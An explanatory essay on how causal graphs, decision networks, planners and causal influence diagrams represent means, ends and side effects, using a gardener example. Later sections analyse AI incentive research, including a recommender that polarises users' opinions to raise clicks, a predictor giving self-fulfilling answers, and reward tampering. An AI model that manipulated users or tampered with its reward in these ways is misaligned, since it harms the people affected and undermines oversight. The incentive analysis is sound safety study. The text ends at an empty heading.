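# Representing means-ends structure in graphical models of agents

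## What is a means-ends relation, and what does a causal graph leave out?

A means-ends relation holds between an agent's action and the outcome the agent does it for. People rely on these relations whenever they explain behaviour by its purpose, and researchers in several fields have tried to add them to causal graphs, the diagrams scientists use for cause and effect. A simple example shows why causal graphs need this addition. A gardener waters a bed of tomato plants, which makes the plants grow and the path beside the bed muddy. The gardener waters to help the plants grow and tolerates the mud.

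A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark direct causal influence. For the gardener it looks like this:

growth ← watering → mud

The arrows from watering to growth and from watering to mud mean the same thing, that changing the watering can change the variable at the arrow's tip. The drawing doesn't show that growth is the reason for watering and mud is a nuisance. A fuller causal model wouldn't show this difference either, but explaining why requires some formal concepts from causal modeling.

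### What a causal model can answer

We can add rain and wet soil to the example. We assume that the gardener waters on fixed days of the week, whatever the weather, and that a roof covers the path, so the path gets muddy only when the watering can spills.

```
rain ──→ wet soil ──→ growth
            ↑
         watering ──→ mud
```

Adding a variable between watering and growth replaces the single arrow with two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a chosen set of variables, because a new variable may lie between them.

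A structural causal model is a causal graph together with an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes and random background factors. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the gardener's equations might be:

- Wet soil = max(Watering, Rain)
- Growth = Wet soil × Healthy roots
- Mud = Watering × Leaky can

Healthy roots and the leaky can are background factors. Two others, not written out, determine which days it rains and which days the gardener waters. The equations contain more information than the graph, which shows that wet soil depends on rain and watering but not that either one alone is enough.

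Three patterns of arrows recur in any such graph. Watering → wet soil → growth is a chain. Watering and growth go together, but once we know whether the soil is wet, knowing about the watering doesn't help us predict growth. Wet soil ← watering → mud is a fork. Wet soil and mud tend to occur on the same days although neither causes the other, and the connection disappears among days with the same watering. Rain → wet soil ← watering is a collider. Rain and watering are unrelated until we learn that the soil is wet; then, if no rain fell, the gardener must have watered. Observation can therefore distinguish a collider from the other two patterns, but it can't distinguish a chain from a fork without further information, such as which event came first, so even ordinary causal arrows rest on assumptions that go beyond the data.

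An intervention sets a variable, or changes the rule that fixes it, from outside the system. A neighbour makes a hard intervention by laying a hose that keeps the bed wet at all times. The equation for wet soil becomes "Wet soil = 1", and the arrows from rain and watering into wet soil are removed. A soft intervention changes the rule but leaves the variable dependent on its causes. If the neighbour instead digs sand into the bed, the soil stays wet only if it has had both rain and watering. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives knocking out a gene as a biological example of a hard intervention and silencing it as an example of a soft one.

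Counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a particular occasion, given what did happen. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference from interventions with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. In general, guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on your winnings. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have made you $10,000 richer. In the gardener example, suppose yesterday was dry, the gardener watered, and the plants grew, so the roots must have been healthy. To find out what would have happened without watering, we keep the dry weather and healthy roots, set watering to 0, and solve the equations again. The soil is then dry and the plants do not grow.

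Watering correlates with both growth and mud. If someone stops the watering in dry weather, both cease, and if the gardener had not watered yesterday, neither would have occurred. Growth and mud differ in small ways, such as how rain affects them, but none of these differences has anything to do with purpose. A potter on the next plot might water identical plants on identical days because the mud makes good clay, with no interest in tomatoes. Every equation would be the same as the gardener's, so the two would share a causal model even though the gardener waters for growth and the potter for mud.

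Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, describes the "fundamental problem" of inferring purposes. All the effects of an action occur together, but the agent intends only some of them, so a complete list of effects does not show which ones were intended. For example, someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets coffee, becomes one coin poorer and uses up water and electricity.

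The gardener and the potter do differ in one way that an experimenter could observe. If the tomatoes stopped needing water and both of them learned of it, the gardener would stop watering and the potter would continue. The graph cannot represent this difference because growth is downstream of watering, so no path of arrows leads from a change in how plants grow to the watering. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the gardener's kind of responsiveness as the central feature of goal-directed agents. In their example, Mr Jones runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he would probably stop if the grass needed no water. They represent this responsiveness with extra nodes that stand for the rules behind the ordinary variables.

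### Means, ends and side effects

An end is an outcome that an agent acts to achieve, or that a trait or device is there to achieve. A means is something that an agent does, or that is present, because it contributes to an end. A side effect is an effect of an action that plays no part in why the agent acted. When a gardener waters a plant to make it grow, growth is the end, watering is a means, and mud is a side effect. Wet soil is both the immediate aim of tipping the can and a means to growth, so the same thing can be an end for one step and a means for another.

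*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a book chapter on intention in criminal law, describes side effects as effects that an agent expects, and might want, but does not act in order to bring about. For example, the gardener might enjoy watching swallows collect mud from the path for their nests, but the mud is still a side effect because the gardener does not water in order to make it.

The best-known case comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man pumps poisoned drinking water into a house. In one version he pumps in order to poison the household. In another he knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this reply does not give the poisoning as a reason for pumping, though she goes on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by announcing them. There is some disagreement over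 whether the second man poisons the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) counts him as doing so, even though he neither intended nor desired the harm. This dispute is about the word "intentionally", and perhaps about blame. On either description, he does not pump in order to poison anyone.

### Why "A for B" is not "A causes B"

Means-ends relations are easy to confuse with causal relations because agents usually choose an action because of what it causes. Anscombe's account includes a version of this connection, since someone who does P in order that Q cannot accept "if P, Q won't happen" and keep that intention. The agent must therefore not believe the action is useless, but the action need not actually work.

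Suppose the gardener has sown a second bed with dead seed. Watering can't make it sprout, so a correct causal graph has no arrow from watering to growth. The gardener still waters the bed to make the seed grow. A graph of the gardener's beliefs would have the arrow, so anyone who draws means and ends on a causal graph has to decide whether it shows the true causal relations or the agent's beliefs about them. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) uses the true relations. Compagno accepts that, as a result, if someone performed magical rites to stay healthy, the intention would leave no trace in the world. This seems too strong. The rites have no effect on health, but a person who lost faith in them would presumably give them up, and an observer could notice that.

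Causes also have effects that nobody seeks. Compagno's example is smoking, which gives pleasure and damages the lungs, though only the pleasure is a reason to smoke. Quitting would end both effects. However, the smoker would quit if cigarettes no longer gave pleasure, but not if they no longer harmed the lungs.

Means-ends explanation also runs in the opposite direction from causation. Watering in June causes growth in August, but the explanation of the watering starts from the growth. Compagno writes the causal claim as "if not A then not B" and the claim about purpose as "if not want(B) then not do(A)". The growth in August cannot cause anything in June, but the gardener already wants and expects it in June.

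Adding a node for the desire, with an arrow into watering, still leaves the means-ends relation out of the graph's structure. The proposal is close to Donald Davidson's view that reasons are causes of action. Compagno rejects it, arguing that such a node would have to depend on its own effects, which would create a causal loop. This objection does not seem decisive, since a desire for growth can come from last year's harvest and does not have to depend on this year's. The problem is that the new arrow is just another causal arrow, and only the node's label connects the desire with the growth at the other end of the graph. If the label were changed to "desire for mud", the graph would describe the potter instead of the gardener, but every arrow would stay the same.

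### Five tests for a representation

Several kinds of diagram are meant to improve on causal graphs. Influence diagrams, for example, have separate nodes for decisions and utilities. Five tests can be used to compare these kinds of diagram.

1. *Does it separate ends from side effects?* The gardener and the potter should come out with different diagrams, and the difference should lie in the structure and its rules of use, so that it has consequences for what the diagram predicts.

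2. *Does it separate things valued for themselves from instruments?* The gardener wants wet soil and wants growth. A diagram that marked both as "wanted" and mud as "not wanted" would pass the first test and fail this one. The difference appears when the two come apart: a gardener who could have growth from dry soil would take it, and would not bother with wet soil that grew nothing. Growth may be an instrument in its turn. Anscombe thought that one can go on asking "What for?" until the agent says in what respect the thing is desirable, and that past this point the question no longer makes sense.

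3. *Does it separate purposive from accidental success?* On the way to the bed the gardener trips, and the can empties over the tomatoes. The gardener wanted the plants watered, and the plants got their water, by luck. Adding a cause in the agent's mind does not remove the problem. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, the intention makes him nervous, and the nerves make him shake. His intention caused the very movement he intended, yet he did not shake intentionally. Nor is regularity enough. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any push, and nobody thinks the bottom is its goal. Bedau's own diagnosis, that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something, is open to dispute, but the marble is a problem for anyone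 who equates a goal with a state that a system reliably reaches.

4. *Does it separate failure from absence of purpose?* A boulder that rolls past a tree misses it, as Compagno observes, but does not fail to hit it. When the gardener waters dead seed and nothing comes up, the gardener has failed. When a burst pipe soaks the same bed and nothing comes up, nothing has failed, or at any rate not at growing tomatoes. In both cases the soil is wet and growth is 0. A representation that passes this test has to keep the end in view when the outcome does not occur, and even when no causal path leads to it.

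5. *Does it show how means nest in longer chains?* Anscombe's man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the household's supply, and fills the supply to poison the household. Each answer to "Why?" leads to the next. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, notes that this order is the reverse of the one in which the agent reasons from end to means. A causal graph does contain the steps in sequence. What it lacks is any mark of where the sequence stops being a plan. Effects run on indefinitely: Gavrilo Princip, in Compagno's example, could not have known that the First World War would end with the Treaty of Versailles. Side branches such as the mud leave the chain at every step, and one action may serve two ends at once, as when the gardener waters for the tomatoes and also to get out of the house.

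## Which diagrams draw "in order to" as an arrow of its own?

The most direct way to put purposes into a graph is to add a second kind of arrow. Someone who knows why the gardener waters can draw an "in order to" arrow from watering to growth, and none from watering to the mud. Decision analysts, software engineers, control engineers and AI researchers have all developed such diagrams. In most of them a person supplies every arrow, but planning programs work out the arrows from descriptions of the available actions.

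### Asking why something matters

Ralph Keeney, a leading decision analyst, advises people facing difficult choices to write down what they care about before they list their options. He argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* that options matter only as means to what people value. For example, he says, people who draft air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of various pollutants, but if they asked those affected what they valued, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs.

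To sort a list of objectives, the analyst asks of each one, "Why is that important?", which is Anscombe's "What for?" used as an interview question. If the person names a further objective that this one helps to bring about, this one is a means, and the analyst draws an arrow from it to the further objective and asks again. If the person can only reply that it just is important, the objective is fundamental. The gardener might say that a full can matters for wetting the soil, wet soil for growth, and growth for having tomatoes to eat.

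Asking why an objective matters sometimes leads to a broader objective that it is part of, rather than to an end that it helps cause. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* gives an example from road safety, where reducing child casualties matters because it is part of reducing human casualties. Keeney therefore uses two diagrams, a hierarchy that breaks fundamental objectives into their parts and a network that connects means to ends. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions for moving through these diagrams, taken from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. In the network, "Why is that important?" leads towards ends, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back towards means. In the hierarchy, "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads up, and "What do you mean by that?" leads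 down.

The network also leaves out causes that a causal graph would include. According to the summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, it should include only means that the decision-maker can realistically control. The gardener's network would leave out rain, even though rain wets the soil just as well as the can does, so the network alone would not be enough to predict growth.

The method also relies on people knowing what they want, or finding out when asked. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people facing decisions with serious personal consequences often miss up to half of the objectives they later accept as important. If the gardener's network has no arrow from watering to "get out of the house", the gardener may still have that objective, and the interview may have been too short to bring it up.

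### Ends that depend on other people

Eric Yu developed a notation called i* (pronounced "i star") in the 1990s to help software engineers understand why an organisation wants a new system. In *Modelling Strategic Relationships for Process Reengineering*, Yu complains that the usual diagrams of a process show what happens but not why. A flow chart of health insurance shows physicians sending treatment plans to the insurer, but not that they do so to get the insurer to pay them.

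Yu's main example in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* is a person trying to arrange a meeting. A means-ends link connects the person's goal, that the meeting be scheduled, to a task, which is one way of scheduling meetings. Task-decomposition links connect that task to its parts, such as collecting people's available dates, finding a suitable slot and getting everyone to agree to it. As Grau, Franch and Maiden explain, several means to the same end are alternatives, while a task needs all of its parts. Yu adds "softgoals", which have no sharp criterion of success. Scheduling by hand gets a minus sign for speed and another for effort, which is why someone might want a computer to do it.

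The notation also has links to show that one actor depends on another. The organiser depends on the participants to turn up, and if a computer collects the dates, the organiser depends on the computer as well. In any dependency, someone else's failure can defeat the actor's goal, and Yu grades dependencies by how bad that would be. If a critical one fails, so does every course of action the actor knows of.

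Yu also distinguishes a dependency from a mere flow. If a cashier would be no worse off without a customer's credit information, the cashier receives the information but does not depend on it. This is close to an experimental test, since one could withhold the information and see whether anything the cashier wants goes wrong, but judging the result requires already knowing what the cashier wants.

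### What the equipment is for

An engineer installs a pump in a plant for a purpose, though the pump has no goals of its own. Morten Lind devised multilevel flow modelling to show such purposes to the people who run power stations and chemical plants. *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control* (Lind, 1982) mentions the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which the operators did not know what was happening in the plant. Control rooms gave readings from individual sensors to operators, who had to work out for themselves which of the plant's functions were still working.

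Lind's diagrams describe a plant by the functions of its parts, such as storing, transporting or blocking mass and energy. A function can have a condition, and another function supports it by making that condition true. In a reactor's cooling circuit, the end is to carry heat from the reactor to the steam generator. This works only while water circulates, so the heat transport has the condition that the flow rate stays well above zero. Circulation requires the pump, which requires a drive to turn its shaft. DTU, the Danish technical university, describes means-end relations like these as connecting the levels of such a model.

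These relations do not follow the layout of the pipes, because a single component may serve several goals and a plant may have several ways of performing one function. Lind also distinguishes descriptive models, which represent how a system behaves, from normative ones, which represent how its designers intend it to behave. Multilevel models are normative, so when the pump stops, heat transport stays in the diagram with its condition unmet, and an operator can trace the problem to the pump.

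*Modeling goals and functions of control and safety systems* reports that engineers have used the method to diagnose faults and analyse alarms, but have found control systems harder to represent than flows of mass and energy. *Means and ends of control* describes controls embedded in a plant as a deep problem for means-end analysis in general. It suggests treating control as a relation that assigns roles to other parts of the system, which gives the plant two entangled hierarchies instead of one.

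### Links that a program works out

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that used a method they called means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that type. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to telephone the shop.

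Later planners stored these reasons in the plan itself. Austin Tate's NONLIN (1977) introduced the causal link, a record that one step supplies a condition that another step needs. Causal links are especially useful in partial-order planning, where the program leaves steps unordered until it must choose an order.

Suppose the tomato bed is behind a locked gate. The gardener has a full can, and wants to end up with wet soil and a locked gate. The planner has these descriptions of the possible steps:

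| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | gate locked | gate open | gate locked |
| Water | gate open, can full | soil wet, path muddy | can full |
| Lock | gate open | gate locked | gate open |

The planner adds two dummy steps. Start supplies whatever is true at the beginning, and Finish needs whatever the gardener wants at the end. The planner then works backwards from Finish:

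1. Finish needs wet soil. The planner adds Water, with a link from Water to Finish labelled "soil wet".
2. Water needs a full can, which Start supplies. It also needs an open gate, so the planner adds Unlock. Unlock needs a locked gate, which Start supplies.
3. Finish needs a locked gate. The gate is locked at the start, so the planner tries a link from Start directly to Finish. But Unlock makes "gate locked" false, and every step has to come between Start and Finish, so no ordering can protect this link. The planner abandons it and adds Lock instead. Lock needs an open gate, which Unlock already supplies.

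The plan now has these links:

```
Start  ── gate locked ──→ Unlock
Start  ── can full ─────→ Water
Unlock ── gate open ────→ Water
Unlock ── gate open ────→ Lock
Water  ── soil wet ─────→ Finish
Lock   ── gate locked ──→ Finish
```

Unlock has to come before Water and before Lock, but the links alone don't settle whether Water or Lock comes first. The planner therefore checks every link against every other step. A third step T threatens a link from step P to step C labelled Q if T makes Q false and the ordering constraints so far allow P < T < C. Lock threatens the link from Unlock to Water because it makes "gate open" false and could come between them. The gardener would then be locked out before watering.

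The planner can remove a threat by moving T before P or after C. Lock can't come before Unlock, because Lock needs the open gate that Unlock supplies. The planner therefore puts Lock after Water, and the finished plan is Unlock, Water, Lock.

The muddy path is in the table but not on any link, because no step requires it. The potter, who wants mud, would carry out the same three steps in the same order, but the link from Water to Finish would be labelled "path muddy". The gardener and the potter have the same causal model of the watering, but their plans have different links.

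### When is a means-end claim true?

Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, give exact conditions for calling an action a means to an end. They use propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about what computer programs do. A model consists of possible states of the world and, for each action, the states it might lead to. The formula [α]φ says that φ is true in every possible outcome of action α, and ⟨α⟩φ says that φ is true in at least one. The symbol ⊤ stands for something that is always true, so ⟨α⟩⊤ says only that α is possible. In a state w:

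- α is a *weakly sufficient* means to φ if ⟨α⟩φ is true in w. Doing α might bring about φ.
- α is a *sufficient* means to φ if [α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤ is true in w. Doing α is possible and will bring about φ.
- α is a *necessary* means to φ if there is some way of reaching φ from w, and every way of reaching it involves doing α at some point.

The second definition needs ⟨α⟩⊤ because an impossible action has no outcomes, so it has none in which φ is false. Without that clause, such an action would count as a sufficient means to every end.

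Their example is a race that begins when the starter's pistol goes off. The pistol isn't loaded, and it sometimes misfires. Loading and then firing it is a weakly sufficient means to starting the race, but not a sufficient one, because it may misfire. It is also a necessary means, since there is no other way to start the race.

Means-end relations cannot always be chained. Hughes and colleagues describe a suitor who reasons that his sweetheart might marry him if he had money, and that robbing her is a means to having money. He concludes that if he robs her, she might marry him. They block this inference by reading the first premise as a claim about normal cases, which exclude those where he has just robbed her. A planner with a full description of the robbery would detect a threat, because the robbery destroys the goodwill that the proposal depends on.

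The definitions also count some actions as means to outcomes they have nothing to do with. For example, firing the pistol counts as a sufficient means to 1 + 1 equalling 2. Requiring that some other action might have failed to bring about φ rules out this case, but not all such cases. Suppose that just before dawn someone flips a switch thirty times, which takes long enough for the sun to come up. A single flip would have ended before sunrise, so the thirty flips still count as a means to it. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the comparison should be with an action of about the same length, but they leave the problem open. A causal graph avoids this problem because it has no path from the switch to the sun.

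Hughes and colleagues define means without reference to what anyone wants. If watering always wets the soil and muddies the path, it is a sufficient means to both. They treat the agent's desire as a separate premise in practical reasoning and postpone its analysis, so their logic covers which ends an action could serve, but not which one the agent is pursuing.

### How the diagrams do on the five tests

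All of these diagrams handle nesting well: they can show long chains of means, and i* also distinguishes alternative means from the joint parts of a task. Most of them also handle failure well, because the end stays in the diagram when the outcome doesn't occur. If a planner's table wrongly lists sprouting as an effect of watering dead seed, the plan links watering to sprouting, and that link still shows what the watering was for when nothing comes up. The exception is the logic of Hughes and colleagues, in which watering isn't a means to sprouting if it can't make the seed sprout, whatever the gardener believes.

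The logic also treats side effects like any other effects, but the diagrams can leave them off the means-ends links. Keeney's method separates what people value for itself from what they value as a means. A plan makes a similar distinction by linking some conditions to the Finish step and others only to further steps.

Accidental success is harder to recognize. Suppose the gardener unlocks the gate, trips, and empties the can over the tomatoes. The soil is now wet, so a program that checks the plan's conditions one by one would move on to locking the gate. To distinguish the accident from deliberate watering, the program would need a record of how the soil got wet.

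The more serious weakness is that a means-ends arrow is usually based only on what someone says the purpose is. An experiment can show that watering does not make the plants grow and is therefore a poor means. But if the gardener claims to water for the tomatoes and really wants the mud, none of these notations has a rule for finding this out. An analyst could check whether the gardener stops watering once the tomatoes no longer need it, and correct the diagram by hand, but this check relies on an idea about purposes that the notation does not contain.

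A planning program is a partial exception, because it uses its links in selecting the steps. If a robot gardener runs such a program, an engineer with access to it can read the links, or delete "soil wet" from the goals and check that the new plan no longer includes watering. Someone who only watches the robot unlock the gate, water the bed and lock the gate again can't tell whether it is following the gardener's plan or the potter's.

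## How do influence diagrams mark goals and instruments?

An influence diagram marks purposes with special nodes, whereas Keeney's networks and Tate's planner use special arrows. One node stands for what the agent is trying to get, another for what the agent decides, and the arrows can all be ordinary causal ones. A researcher can then look for means by following the arrows from the decision to the goal.

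### From decision trees to causal diagrams

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s to help people think through complicated decisions. The usual tool at the time was the decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every combination of choices and chance events. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* calls these trees awkward to handle. Their original paper circulated only as a technical report from 1981 until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it, as Horvitz explains in *From the Guest Editor…* (2005).

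Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of someone who chooses a holiday activity after seeing a weather forecast:

```
weather ──→ forecast ····→ activity
   │                          │
   └─────→ satisfaction ←─────┘
```

Weather and forecast are chance nodes, which the traveller doesn't control. Activity is a decision node. Satisfaction is a utility node, which measures how well things turn out for the traveller. The dotted arrow is an information link, which means that the traveller sees the forecast before choosing. The forecast may or may not change the choice.

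The solid arrows in early influence diagrams didn't have to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, show this with a bet on a fair coin, much like the $10,000 bet that Wang, Richardson and Robins describe. The choice of side helps to determine who wins a given flip but doesn't change the odds, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. Heckerman and Shachter introduced the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams in which everything a decision affects lies downstream of it.

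Heckerman and Shachter's rule covers only the effects of decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same name for diagrams in which all the arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment, and an appendix shows why this stricter rule matters. Its example can be adapted to the gardener. Suppose the soil gets wet whenever the gardener waters and at no other time. One analyst draws watering → wet soil → growth. Another draws wet soil and growth as separate effects of watering. Both diagrams predict correctly for every possible watering schedule, and both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's rule. But in the second diagram no arrow leaves wet soil, so it looks like a side effect, just as mud does.

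### Policies and equations

In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues use, a causal influence diagram is a causal graph without loops whose nodes are chance, decision or utility nodes. Utility nodes have numerical values and no outgoing arrows. If there are several, the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. A policy is the agent's rule for making the decision based on what it observes at the time, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

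A structural causal influence model adds an equation for every chance and utility node in the diagram, and probabilities for the background factors. The decision node has no equation until the agent picks a policy. The policy then serves as that equation, giving an ordinary structural causal model that can be used to analyze interventions and counterfactuals. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed models of this kind in 2002 under another name.

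Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead draw them for machine learning systems and ask what a system would do if it chose well. AI safety researchers still use the diagrams this way. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

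### What an agent would like to know and to change

Three older or simpler concepts help to explain the one that comes closest to "means". Suppose that it rains on half of all days, that growth adds 10 to the gardener's utility, and that carrying the watering can subtracts 3. The roots are healthy, so the bed needs only wet soil to grow. Watering every day gives an average utility of 10 − 3 = 7, and never watering gives 5. If the gardener could see beforehand whether it will rain, watering only on dry days would give 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Rain has *value of information* because the gardener can do better by observing it before deciding. It also has *value of control* because a gardener who could make it rain every day would get 10. If the gardener can see beforehand whether it will rain, there is also a *response incentive* on rain, which means that under every optimal policy, changing the rain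 would sometimes change the watering.

A variable can be useful to observe even if controlling it would be useless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to get fit. The system can observe the user's step count but not their exercise. Exercise also makes the user's gym clothes dirty, so seeing the clothes would help the system estimate the exercise, but dirtying them in some other way wouldn't make the user fitter.

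Value of control nearly identifies the means to an agent's goals, but it also includes things the agent can't influence. The gardener, for example, would like to make it rain but can't. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it can't cause it. To predict behaviour, a concept must count only the control that the agent can exert through its decision.

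### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can affect its utility through that variable. Defining this precisely requires a nested counterfactual, which separates the decision's effect through the variable from its other effects.

Carey and colleagues explain the idea with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results directly, and also indirectly by changing how many students attend. Suppose the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. No lecturer could easily arrange this, but we can use a structural causal model to compute what the test results would be. We first solve the model's equations with the lecture online and note the attendance. We then solve them again with the lecture offline, keeping the background factors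 the same and holding attendance at the noted value.

In general, let D be the decision, X the variable of interest and U the total utility. X_d is the value that X would have if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else responded to the decision the agent actually takes. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some possible situation pa_D in which the agent might decide, and some alternative decision d, such that

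E_π*[ U_{X_d} | pa_D ] ≠ E_π*[ U | pa_D ]

The right-hand side is the utility the agent can expect in that situation. The left-hand side is the utility it could expect if X alone responded to d. Statisticians call the difference a natural indirect effect, the part of an effect that runs through a chosen intermediate variable.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the definition to a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions influence how often the user clicks. Posts is the decision node and clicks is the utility node:

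```
posts ──→ opinions ──→ clicks
  │                       ↑
  └───────────────────────┘
```

Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. The system can show ordinary posts (0) or polarising posts (1). Sixty per cent of users are susceptible, which means that polarising posts give them extreme opinions. Clicks are counted per hundred posts:

- Opinion = Posts × Susceptible
- Clicks = 10 − 5 × Posts + 20 × Opinion

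With ordinary posts, nobody's opinions become extreme and the system gets 10 clicks. With polarising posts it gets 10 − 5 + 20 × 0.6 = 17 on average, so showing polarising posts is the only optimal policy. For the nested counterfactual, we keep the polarising posts but give every user the opinion that ordinary posts would have left them with, which is 0. The system then gets 10 − 5 = 5 clicks.

Since 5 is not 17, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The term fits this case well, because users like polarising posts slightly less than ordinary ones, and the posts are useful only for changing people's opinions.

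### Reading incentives from the graph

The equations are often unknown, but Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove a criterion that uses only the graph. A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations and probabilities that fits the diagram produces the incentive.

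The first half of the theorem, soundness, is that without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the equations are. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then changing X does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

The second half, completeness, is that whenever there is such a path, some equations produce the incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing an example in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X had responded as though the decision were 0, the variables after it would have copied that 0, and the utility would have been 0. Completeness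 means that no test using only the graph could rule out more cases without sometimes being wrong.

In the gardener's diagram, growth is the utility node. Wet soil can be a means for the gardener because it lies on a path from watering to growth. Mud and rain can't be, because neither lies on such a path. Rain has a path to growth, but there is no path from watering to rain.

Designers can use the theorem to remove an unwanted incentive by breaking the path on either side of X. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a system that answers questions and gets a reward if its answer is correct. If someone asks it about next week's price of a share and traders read the answer, the answer may move the price. The system then has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. Stuart Armstrong proposes tossing a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer, but the system gets a reward of 0 however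 accurate it was. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system gets a reward for accuracy. Heads removes the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so there is no complete path from the answer through the world to the reward in either case. For the recommender, designers could instead base the reward on the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts.

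A path can also run through a later decision by the same agent. Suppose the gardener wipes a moisture gauge in the morning and reads it before deciding whether to water. The path runs from wiping to the reading, along an information link to watering, and then to growth. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The gardener wants the reading to be accurate and gains nothing by making it high or low. Wet soil is a different kind of means because it helps the plants whether or not the gardener knows about it.

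### Why a path is not enough

The theorem lets a researcher rule out a means but not establish one, because an arrow shows only a possible dependence. For example, a diagram may have an arrow from opinions to clicks even though the actual equation for clicks may not include opinions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore write that a diagram can only "assert the absence of instrumental goals, and never their presence".

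The recommender example shows how much the graph does not determine. The table below gives the earlier equations, along with two alternative equations for clicks. Susceptible users still make up 60 per cent of users, and the last column gives the nested counterfactual.

| Equation for clicks | Ordinary posts | Polarising posts | Polarising posts, opinions as after ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|---|
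| A: 10 − 5 × Posts + 20 × Opinion | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| B: 10 + 5 × Posts + 0 × Opinion | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| C: 10 + 25 × Posts − 20 × Opinion | 10 | 23 | 35 |

All three versions fit the same diagram, and in all three the best policy is to show polarising posts and 60 per cent of users end up with extreme opinions. In version A, the extreme opinions are the system's means of getting more clicks. In version B, they make no difference to clicks (the last two columns are equal), so there is no instrumental control incentive. The system polarises users as a side effect of showing them posts they like to click on.

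In Version C, users love the polarising posts, but those whose opinions become extreme click less. The system polarises people even though this reduces their clicks, so their extreme opinions are a side effect. Yet 35 is not equal to 23, so by the formal definition there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The definition uses "≠" rather than "<", so it tests whether the effect on opinions matters, but not whether it helps.

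In version C, the system does have a reason to control opinions, because it would benefit from keeping them moderate if it could do so without giving up the polarising posts. But someone who reads "instrumental control incentive on opinions" as "the system changes opinions in order to get clicks" would be right about A and wrong about C. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' informal definition of an instrumental goal avoids this misreading by requiring that the agent can cause an event and that the event in turn increases the agent's reward. Extreme opinions meet both conditions in A but only the first in C.

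Even a helpful effect may play no part in the agent's choice. With the equation changed to 10 + 5 × Posts + 20 × Opinion, polarising posts earn 27 clicks, or 15 if opinions stay as ordinary posts would leave them. The change in opinions adds 12 clicks, but the system would prefer polarising posts to ordinary ones even without them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues is more refined here, because it includes only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does.

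They also note that the graph can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that its accuracy depends on the causal knowledge used to build it. The analysis assumes that the agent finds the best policy, but a weak system may never discover that changing people's opinions helps it achieve its goal.

### Who chooses the utility node?

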